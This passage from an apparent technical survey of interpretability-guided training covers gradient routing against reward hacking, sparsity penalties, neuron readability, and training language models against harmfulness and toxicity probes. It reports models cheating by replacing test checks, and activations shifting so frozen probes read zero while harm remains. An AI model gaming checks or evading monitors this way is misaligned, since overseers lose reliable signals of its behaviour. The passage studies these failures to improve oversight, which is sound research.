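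Soligo and colleagues also give an example of a sparse layout helping oversight. In the video game Pong, the trained network had strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent followed the ball, so the agent relied on the opponent's position and might have failed against one that played differently. When they removed this input and retrained the agent, performance fell only slightly.

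### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets developers choose which group does which job, unlike the penalties above. Developers choose which weights may change in response to which training data, without adding anything to the loss. After training, they delete the weights that learned from the unwanted examples. If the unwanted behaviour disappears and the rest of the model still works, this is causal evidence that training put the behaviour in those weights.

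Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They froze a language model's weights and added two sets of new neurons to every MLP, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. A monitor flags some of the answers in which the model cheats. The two adapters then learn from

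retain: g(unflagged) + g(anchor)

forget: g(unflagged) + 2 · g(flagged)

where g is the gradient from each kind of answer. Anchor answers come from separate training with the forget adapter switched off, so that the model learns to work without it. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter. The monitor never affects the reward for the main task.

In the largest reinforcement learning test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and to return its solution along with the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught only replaced checks. With the forget adapter in place, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly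 zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

The control run matters because deleting any trained part of a network might disrupt its behaviour. Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters without routing, so that both learned from every answer, then deleted the same adapter. After the deletion, the model solved about as many problems but still cheated about 22% of the time. So the routing had concentrated the cheating in the forget adapter.

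This experiment gives less evidence about cheating that the monitor misses. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so the retain adapter could have learned tricks that the monitor didn't catch. But those tricks never became common, perhaps because the model was already earning high rewards by replacing the check. Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments, and in some of them it kept using undetected tricks throughout training. Routing still left less cheating than any other method they tested, though they aren't sure why. The forget adapter may absorb what the model learns from unflagged cheating, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

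Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills, because the adapter learns from honest answers too. The anchor training is meant to prevent this. Leaving out this training made no significant difference on the number puzzles, but performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the toy environments.

A successful deletion also doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to misbehave. In another experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled a fifth of the cheating attempts for routing. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. After they deleted the forget adapter, it cheated on none, while the control without routing cheated on about 80%. But the original model, with neither adapter, cheated on about 30%. Its weights were frozen during training, so whatever let it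 cheat was still there, and the retain adapter must have changed how it responded to the instruction. The experiment also used only one training run per method. Without the instruction to cheat, cheating rates were low for most methods, and the control solved more tasks honestly than the routed model did.

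## Penalties on activations

Developers can also limit how many of a network's neurons activate on each input, or how strongly they activate, without targeting a particular concept. They do this to make single neurons readable. If only a few neurons respond to each input, an auditor has fewer to examine, and training has less room to spread one concept across many neurons or pack many concepts into one neuron.

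### L1 penalties and top-k activation

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the activations:

L_task + λ · Σ |a_i|

An L1 penalty falls by the same amount when an activation drops from 0.1 to 0 as when one drops from 5.1 to 5, so training tends to switch weak activations off completely. A penalty on squares would fall by 0.01 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, which puts little pressure on weak activations. The L1 penalty also favours concentrating activation in fewer units. The activation vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have length 2, but their L1 penalties are 4 and 2.

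As the single-neuron example showed, a network can lower this penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights that read them. The same problem can arise in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread trained theirs on the squared rebuilding error plus 5 times the L1 penalty. Developers commonly fix the length of each dictionary direction so that the autoencoder can't shrink an activation and compensate by lengthening its direction.

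Suppose the autoencoder uses only one direction, of length one, and its true strength is x. The best activation a minimises (x − a)² + 5a, which gives a = x − 2.5. A true strength of 10 becomes 7.5, and anything below 2.5 becomes zero. The autoencoder works on a copy of the activations, so the penalty doesn't change the model's own function. If developers put the same penalty on the model's own neurons and blocked rescaling, later layers would receive the weakened signals.

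Top-k activation instead limits the number of active neurons. The network keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 the activations (3, 0.2, 1, 2) become (3, 0, 0, 2). Halving all four leaves the same two neurons active, so shrinking the whole layer does not reduce the number of active neurons. The surviving activations also keep their full strength. But k is the same for every token, even though some tokens need more neurons than others. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models used a mild version of this rule.

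### Softmax linear units

Researchers can also make neurons compete through the activation function, with no extra term in the loss. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this for the MLP layers of transformers. They started from GeLU, a common activation function that is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and depends only on a neuron's own input x. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

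SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Because the exponential grows fast, a neuron with a large input accounts for most of the total and suppresses the others. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give activations of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a concept represented by one neuron keeps almost all of its strength. Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0.25 for each neuron, so a concept spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength.

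Used alone, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. This removed the overall loss, and models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent trend across the other tests.

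To measure readability, three of the researchers looked at 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
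| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model the gain is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The raters also judged a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function, and its share was about halfway between the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore not have come from competition between neurons.

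Still, the SoLU models helped researchers begin to understand layers on which they had made little progress. In the early layers, they found three neurons that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English.

### How normalisation restores small activations

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by letting superposition back in. Take a layer of four neurons, with one concept that sits on the first neuron and another spread over the first two. For the spread concept, the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0):

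1. The exponentials are 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 7.44.
2. Each of the first two neurons gets 2.72 / 7.44 = 0.37 of the total, so SoLU gives (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0).
3. The average is 0.18. Subtracting it leaves (0.18, 0.18, −0.18, −0.18).
4. The standard deviation is also 0.18, and dividing by it gives (1, 1, −1, −1).

The same steps for the other cases, leaving out the LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets, give these results.

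| Concepts present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread over two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the spread concept's largest activation is about a tenth of the single-neuron concept's. After the LayerNorm, both vectors have length 2, so the next weights receive the two concepts at equal strength. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where a spread concept's activations are small.

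When both concepts are present, the one spread across neurons almost vanishes, even after the LayerNorm. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis of two tiers of features, in which those aligned with neurons dominate and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

The LayerNorm also cancels the competition between neurons. Every neuron in the layer has the same softmax denominator, and dividing a whole vector by one number makes no difference to a LayerNorm's output:

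LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

So a network that used x · exp(x) would compute the same function without a softmax. But its activations before the LayerNorm would differ, and because the softmax denominator varies from token to token, a neuron might be most active on different passages. A rater could therefore see different passages even though the model's outputs are the same.

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by hand. Weak activations after the LayerNorm were much more likely to come from unrelated text than weak activations before it. The researcher knew which examples were which, so the sorting could have been biased. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the rating method too, because researchers can learn little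 about a neuron's weaker activations from its strongest ones, particularly once they design models to make the strongest ones readable.

Their remark that two networks can perform equivalent computations while one is far more legible also needs some care because, as with the sparse and dense models, similar losses don't show that two networks compute the same function. The exact equivalence is between SoLU and the plain exponential, when each is followed by a LayerNorm.

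### What a network gives up by storing fewer features

If a penalty leaves superposition no way back in, the network has to drop features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in a follow-up later in 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of hidden activations h and then rebuild it:

h = W · x

x̂ = relu(Wᵀ · h + b)

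The loss is the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and two hidden activations, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important and ignored the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them does damage less often.

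An L1 penalty on h removed the superposition but raised the loss. We can see why in a smaller case where a single hidden activation represents two features. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance 0.2.

The network can store both x₁ and x₂ as h = x₁ − x₂, then reconstruct x₁ when h is positive and x₂ when h is negative. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens 1% of the time, so the average loss is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. Alternatively, the network can store only x₁ and always output 0.1 for x₂, which gives an average loss of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018.

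| | Both features stored | Only the first stored |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Average size of h | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

Adding the penalty changes the better option from storing both features to dropping the second one. The network can't avoid the penalty by scaling h down, because the same W computes h and reconstructs the features from it, so the reconstructed features would shrink too.

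This is a functional change, because the network now gives 0.1 for the second feature whether or not the feature is present. Neither a frozen probe nor a refit one could detect that feature in h, and later layers couldn't use it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that language models probably benefit a good deal from superposition, since many of the things they know about come up very rarely, such as people with only a modest public presence. Consistent with that warning, SoLU models performed worse without the LayerNorm and recovered when it was added. Elhage and colleagues called the recovery circumstantial evidence for superposition. It is only circumstantial because the LayerNorm may also have helped by fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why they first added it.

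### Neurons in ordinary models, reassessed in 2026

Researchers argued for these penalties on the assumption that neurons in ordinary models are mostly unreadable. A 2023 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Several studies from autumn 2026 dispute this.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. One neuron first detected "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself"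 as well. Those inputs might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the trained neuron.

Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several more specific ones. If networks respond to limited capacity this way, an activation penalty might merge related concepts instead of separating unrelated ones, and the network would still lose distinctions it could otherwise have made.

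In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) measured what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

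One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to seemingly unrelated topics, but its output is the same name each time. An activation penalty that pushed the two inputs onto separate neurons might therefore not help the later layers.

Cammarata's 90% is not directly comparable with the 35% that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary models. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, accepts related offshoots as part of one job, and had much better tools than Elhage and colleagues, who relied on a two-minute look at 20 passages. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% also depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, but this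 figure covers strong activations, and the hidden features in the SoLU models seemed to be in the weak ones.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested how much weak activations matter. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its blocks of neurons (the experts). On each token they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The model had not been trained for this top-k activation, so ordinary training had already made the experts fairly sparse. Descriptions of neurons written by AI agents also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.

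That result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is the strongest remaining argument for an activation penalty, since readable neurons are of limited use to an auditor if each token involves hundreds of thousands of them. The 2.9% is also an average, so it could hide large changes on a few inputs, as with sparse attention.

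Unpenalised neurons are already somewhat useful for oversight. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that detect harmful text without using any labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Neuron readings also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and suggested that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An activation penalty lowers performance, so to be worth using, it would have to improve on what auditors can already do with unpenalised neurons and trained probes.

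## Probe scores inside the loss function

An L1 penalty treats all activations alike, whatever they represent. Developers who want to target one concept can fit a probe for it and penalise the probe's score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They penalised a probe's score inside a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and language models optimised using the corrected reward became less sycophantic. If the probe is part of the loss itself, gradient descent can also use each weight's effect on the probe's score to lower that score directly.

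### The gradient through a probe

A linear probe's score is s = w · h + b. If the activation h changes by a small vector δ, the score changes by w · δ, so the gradient of the score is the probe's own direction:

∂s/∂h = w

A step of −η · w lowers the score by η · |w|², and no other step of the same length lowers it further. Training moves weights, not activations, so the program applies the chain rule:

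∂s/∂θ = Jᵀ · w

where J records how much each entry of h responds to each weight. The weights best placed to push h against w receive the largest updates. Since w is the same for every token of every text, the pushes from different texts all point the same way. Any weights that can add one fixed vector to every activation will feel the sum of those pushes.

The probe scores an answer after the model has generated it, and the gradient can't pass back through the choice of words. The gradient therefore carries no information about which other words would have been less harmful. A probe at layer 19 also sends no gradient to the layers above it, because its score doesn't depend on them. If the model's behaviour improves, it's because those later layers react to altered activations.

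### A shift that silences a frozen probe

This example reuses the earlier probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, on four texts. The penalty on a score s is a hinge, max(0, s + 1), which stops lowering the score once it is at or below −1. At the start of training, the penalty is 3 and 4 for the two harmful texts and zero for the harmless ones.

Now add (−1.6, 0.8), which is −0.8 · w, to every activation. Each score falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4.

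| Text | Activation | Score | Shifted activation | Frozen probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.4, 1.8) | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | 3 | (1.4, 2.8) | −1 | 3 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | −2 | (−1.6, 1.8) | −6 | −2 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | −1 | (−0.6, 2.8) | −5 | −1 |

The penalty is now zero, and the frozen probe flags none of the texts. Refitting the probe changes its offset from −1 to 3 but leaves its direction at (2, −1), and the refit probe separates the texts exactly as before.

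No constant shift, however large, can defeat a refit probe. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a constant guess does as well as any linear probe, measured by any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if every class has the same average activation. In the example, the harmful average is (2.5, 1.5) and the harmless average is (0.5, 1.5). They differ by (2, 0), and adding the same vector to both doesn't change that difference.

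The shift moves the network's computation almost without changing it. A later layer that computes W · h plus an offset could cancel the shift by subtracting W times the shift from the offset. Normalisation prevents exact cancellation, because the shift changes the length of each activation by a different amount. The outputs will therefore probably change somewhat, but the penalty doesn't push them towards harmless answers.

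### Frozen and adaptive probes compared

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares frozen probes with two kinds of adaptive probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments of the same design in full and gives numerical results.

The researchers began with two chat models that complied with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a modified Llama 3 8B. They fitted probes on answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, giving every token the label of its answer. Then they trained each model for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of those answers at layer 19. Training lowered the sum of the hinge penalty on these scores and a KL term. The KL term was computed on 16 ordinary exchanges and kept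 the model's behaviour on them close to the original.

The researchers kept a continuously updated probe's weights between steps and trained them further on the labelled answers, using the model's new activations. For a retrained probe, they fitted new weights from scratch each time.

They also tried a detector they call a polytope, made of 16 probes that read a re-encoded version of the activation. Harmless activations have to fall on the safe side of all 16 boundaries, and harmful activations have to cross at least one.

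The table gives results for 40 harmful requests not used in training. The harm score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much usable help an answer gives. The AUROC is for a newly trained linear probe at its best layer.

| Detector in the loss | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Fresh-probe AUROC, Mistral | Fresh-probe AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
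| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

When the probes were frozen, the penalty went to zero but most of the harm remained, because harmful and harmless activations shifted together along −w, as in the two-dimensional example. On Llama, the harmful activations crossed the probe's boundary within the first five steps.

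Adaptive probes removed most of the harm. Whether the probe is updated or retrained seems to matter little. On Llama, retraining did better with the linear probe and worse with the polytope. Gaps of that size may also be noise, since the Llama model trained against the updated linear probe scored 0.22 here and 0.35 in another evaluation on the same 40 requests. The gap between frozen and adaptive probes is much larger and appears for both models and every type of detector the researchers tried.

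The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Applied to the starting models with 5,000 pairs, DPO lowered the harm score to 0.11 on Mistral but only to 0.59 on Llama.

The models' abilities declined modestly, partly because the researchers chose for each run the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's original average score on three benchmarks. Instruction-following fell most. On Llama, it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with an updated probe and to 0.52 with a frozen one, so updating the probe to follow the moving direction can't be the main reason for the drop.

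### What the models wrote instead

Despite the workshop paper's title, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts from the chosen checkpoints trained with updated probes. Some responses changed the subject. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally flavourful dish and gave a recipe for shrimp pasta. Other responses looked like compliance but contained only placeholders. Many others were broken text, especially from Mistral. A request for a plan to post fake customer reviews produced a numbered list of more than 60 empty items.

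These are functional changes, and they make the model less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. But Mistral's score of 0.01 doesn't show near-perfect judgement, since a model that breaks down on harmful prompts would get the same score. The probe penalises one kind of answer but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

The researchers also tested the models on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The trained models refused at most 6% of them, compared with 1% or 2% for the starting models. This is only partly reassuring, because the test counts refusals. Models that deflect or give garbled answers instead of refusing could do the same with harmless questions without raising the count.

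The improvement was also easy to undo by accident. The researchers fine-tuned four of the adaptively trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. One model's harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. On the same data, the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional safety training, rose from 0.11 to 0.12. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal in conventionally trained models too, but seldom this completely. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training made a small update that later training overrode.

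Training Qwen3-14B against dishonesty, with probes at 16 layers, made its answers under pressure more consistent with what it said when asked plainly. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed memos, but after training against the polytope it pointed to the fossil evidence. The share of consistent answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 with the polytope. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint from up to 30 using the same 100-question test that they report.

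### Why refitting changes the outcome

In the example of the four texts, the refit probe has an offset of 3 after the shift, so the harmful texts score 2 and 3 again and the penalty returns to its original value. Shifting further only leads to another refit. To lower the penalty, training now has to change how harmful and harmless texts differ, which it can do in broadly two ways.

The network can lower the probe's score in two ways. It can bring the average activations of the two classes together, which *LEACE* proves would prevent every linear probe at that layer from telling them apart. It can also write different answers. The researchers fitted the probe to a fixed set of labelled answers but applied the penalty to answers the model had just written. As long as the network still represents the two classes of labelled answers differently, new answers can score low by resembling the harmless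 ones.

The fresh probes in the table suggest that the models mostly took the second way. AUROC barely moved, whereas it would have fallen towards 0.5 if the classes had merged. A plausible explanation is that repeated pushes at layer 19 produce activations that the later layers can't use well, so harmful answers degrade, while the KL term protects ordinary exchanges from the same damage. Once the new text no longer reads as harmful, the hinge term falls to zero and the pushing stops. This would explain the broken text, but the experiments don't test it directly.

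The updated probes also turned by up to about 90 degrees over training. A pure shift would have changed only their offsets, so the activations must have changed in other ways too. The angle is harder to interpret for probes retrained from scratch, because two good probes for the same concept can point in quite different directions even when the model hasn't changed.

The evidence on monitoring has some gaps. Both papers report that harm stays readable. The workshop abstract reports this for every layer, but the longer paper finds that some later layers are harder to read when training used retrained probes. The AUROCs in the table also come from labelled answers that the trained model didn't write. They show that the network still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when it reads those answers. They don't show whether a fresh probe would catch the harmful answers this model still gives,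 which matters more for monitoring.

A model trained against the updated linear probe turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, but the fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". This example suggests that the fresh probe picks up harmful-sounding words even when the output is harmless. A developer who took those scores as evidence of continuing misbehaviour would be wrong, as was the developer who took the frozen probe's low scores as evidence that misbehaviour had stopped.

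### Toxicity, with and without a gradient through the probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training through a probe with training that uses the same kind of probe only to rank answers. Their model, Gemma-3-1B without safety training, had to reply to toxic online comments. They averaged the layer-20 activations over each reply and fitted probes to predict whether a separate text classifier would label the reply toxic.

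In their supervised method, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments while training lowered

L_task + λ · p

where p is a frozen probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. The intended use is training on unfiltered text without picking up its tone. The words in this setting come from the dataset, so the model can't lower the penalty by writing something kinder. It can only represent the same toxic comments differently, and a shift against w is the obvious way to do that.

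Fine-tuning without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, the share was 35%, whether Wehner and Fritz used one probe or ten. They used a single training seed and tested 100 prompts, so the difference is three replies.

The penalty may have been weak because it used the probe's probability, whose gradient, p(1 − p) · w, is largest at p = 0.5 and nearly vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. The gradient for a text with a score of 5 is almost 40 times smaller than for one with a score of 0. But this can't fully explain the weak effect, because with ten probes used in turn, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 lowered toxicity only from 37% to 34%, compared with 40% for the run without a penalty in that set of experiments.

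Wehner and Fritz's other method uses DPO. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe ranked them. They then trained on pairs in which the reply with the lowest probe score was preferred and the one with the highest was rejected. Gradients pass through the word probabilities but not through the probe, so nothing pushes activations along −w. For comparison, they also ranked the replies with the text classifier.

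| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

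All three DPO runs reduced toxicity from 23%, and the ordinary classifier reduced it most. This is unsurprising because the classifier also judged the final outputs and toxicity is easy to see in text. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a convenient test case and expect probes to be more valuable for traits that are not visible in outputs, such as deception.

The supervised runs are consistent with a small evasion. Compared with the run that had no probe, the single training probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower and the refit probes' AUROC was slightly higher. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores but mostly preserved their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

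After DPO, toxicity was hardest for probes to detect in the run trained with the text classifier, which didn't use activations. This is surprising because training that favours low probe scores should leave behind the toxic replies that the probe misses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a preference objective based on probe scores helps preserve the distinction the probe relies on. However, the objective rewards differences in word probabilities and doesn't require the model to preserve any particular activation. With one seed and results that Wehner and Fritz call noisy, the ranking of the three runs may not replicate. The safer conclusion, as with benign fine-tuning, is that leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will still work afterwards.

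### Why more frozen probes add little

Wehner and Fritz found that using ten frozen probes at once was no better a defence than using one in supervised training, even though the probes differed. They had fitted each probe to its own 500 examples, and the average cosine between two probes' directions was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

One shift can lower all ten probes' scores because the probes' directions partly align. Suppose each direction has length one and every pair has a cosine of 0.25. The sum of the ten directions has length √(10 + 90 × 0.25) = 5.7, and its dot product with each direction is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. A step of length one against the sum therefore lowers every probe's score by 3.25 / 5.7 = 0.57. A step of the same length against one probe's direction would lower that probe's score by 1, so lowering all ten scores by 1 takes a step only about 1.75 times as long.

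The score of a held-out probe with the same cosine to the other ten would drop by 2.5 / 5.7 = 0.44 per unit step. That could make the probe's old threshold useless without changing its AUROC, the only figure Wehner and Fritz report for held-out probes.

### Adversarial removal of attributes

Researchers on fairness were training against adaptive probes well before anyone applied the idea to chat models. Their aim was a network whose activations carried no information about, for example, a person's race or gender. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the standard method on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector h, a classifier used h for a main task, such as telling positive from negative sentiment, and an *adversary* tried to predict the author's attribute from h. The adversary learned to lower its own loss L_adv,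 while the encoder learned to lower

L_task − λ · L_adv

To do this, the program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the encoder.

The method appeared to work, because the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance for two equally common groups. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data.

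| Main task and attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new classifier scored 56.0%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of up to five adversaries helped in some cases but never removed the attribute completely. Restarting the adversary at intervals gave no further improvement. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score during training without checking it against a separately trained classifier.

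The adversary may have fallen short partly because the encoder kept changing as the adversary learned. The adaptive probes for harmfulness had much more time to adjust, since the researchers trained the linear probe for 2,000 steps after every update to the model.

The refit classifier also needs to be tested on data from other sources. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the age and gender experiments and added such a test. Without adversarial training, a classifier identified age groups with 67.9% accuracy on new authors from the original collection, but with only about 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, because it had learned quirks of the original sample. Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, and they say their results leave open whether adversarial training removes bias. Any refit probe,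 including one for harmfulness, needs the same check.

The harmfulness studies do fairly well on that count. Fresh linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on a dataset not used for training or evaluation. However, its harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so differences in style could have helped the probes tell them apart.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that most well-known methods still fail to remove demographic information, and that removing it can make the main predictions worse. On one dataset, the method that worked lowered the scores of independent probes from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, but the AUROC of the main predictions fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

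They explain the cost with a simple bound. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of two groups for which the right answer is yes, and let e₀ and e₁ be a classifier's error rates on them. If the classifier says yes equally often in both groups, as it must when its activations contain no information about the group, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

For a disease that affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

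The same bound applies to a chat model's refusals. The model should refuse every harmful request and no harmless ones, so the right-hand side is 1. If training completely removed the difference between the two groups from the activations that the decision depends on, the model would refuse both at the same rate, and refusing more harmful requests would mean refusing more harmless ones too. A fairness researcher counts a successful refit probe as a failure of the training, but developers who want a model to refuse only harmful requests need the information to stay in the activations.

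## Probe scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

When a probe is part of the loss, it gives gradient descent a direction in which to push the activations. Developers can avoid this by using the probe's score as a reward instead. Wehner and Fritz's preference training was similar because it used the probe only to rank replies.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and let h be the activations that the probe reads for that answer. The average reward is

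E[R] = Σ π(y) · R(y, h)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A change in the weights can raise this average by making some answers more probable or by changing the activations that go with them. The product rule gives a term for each:

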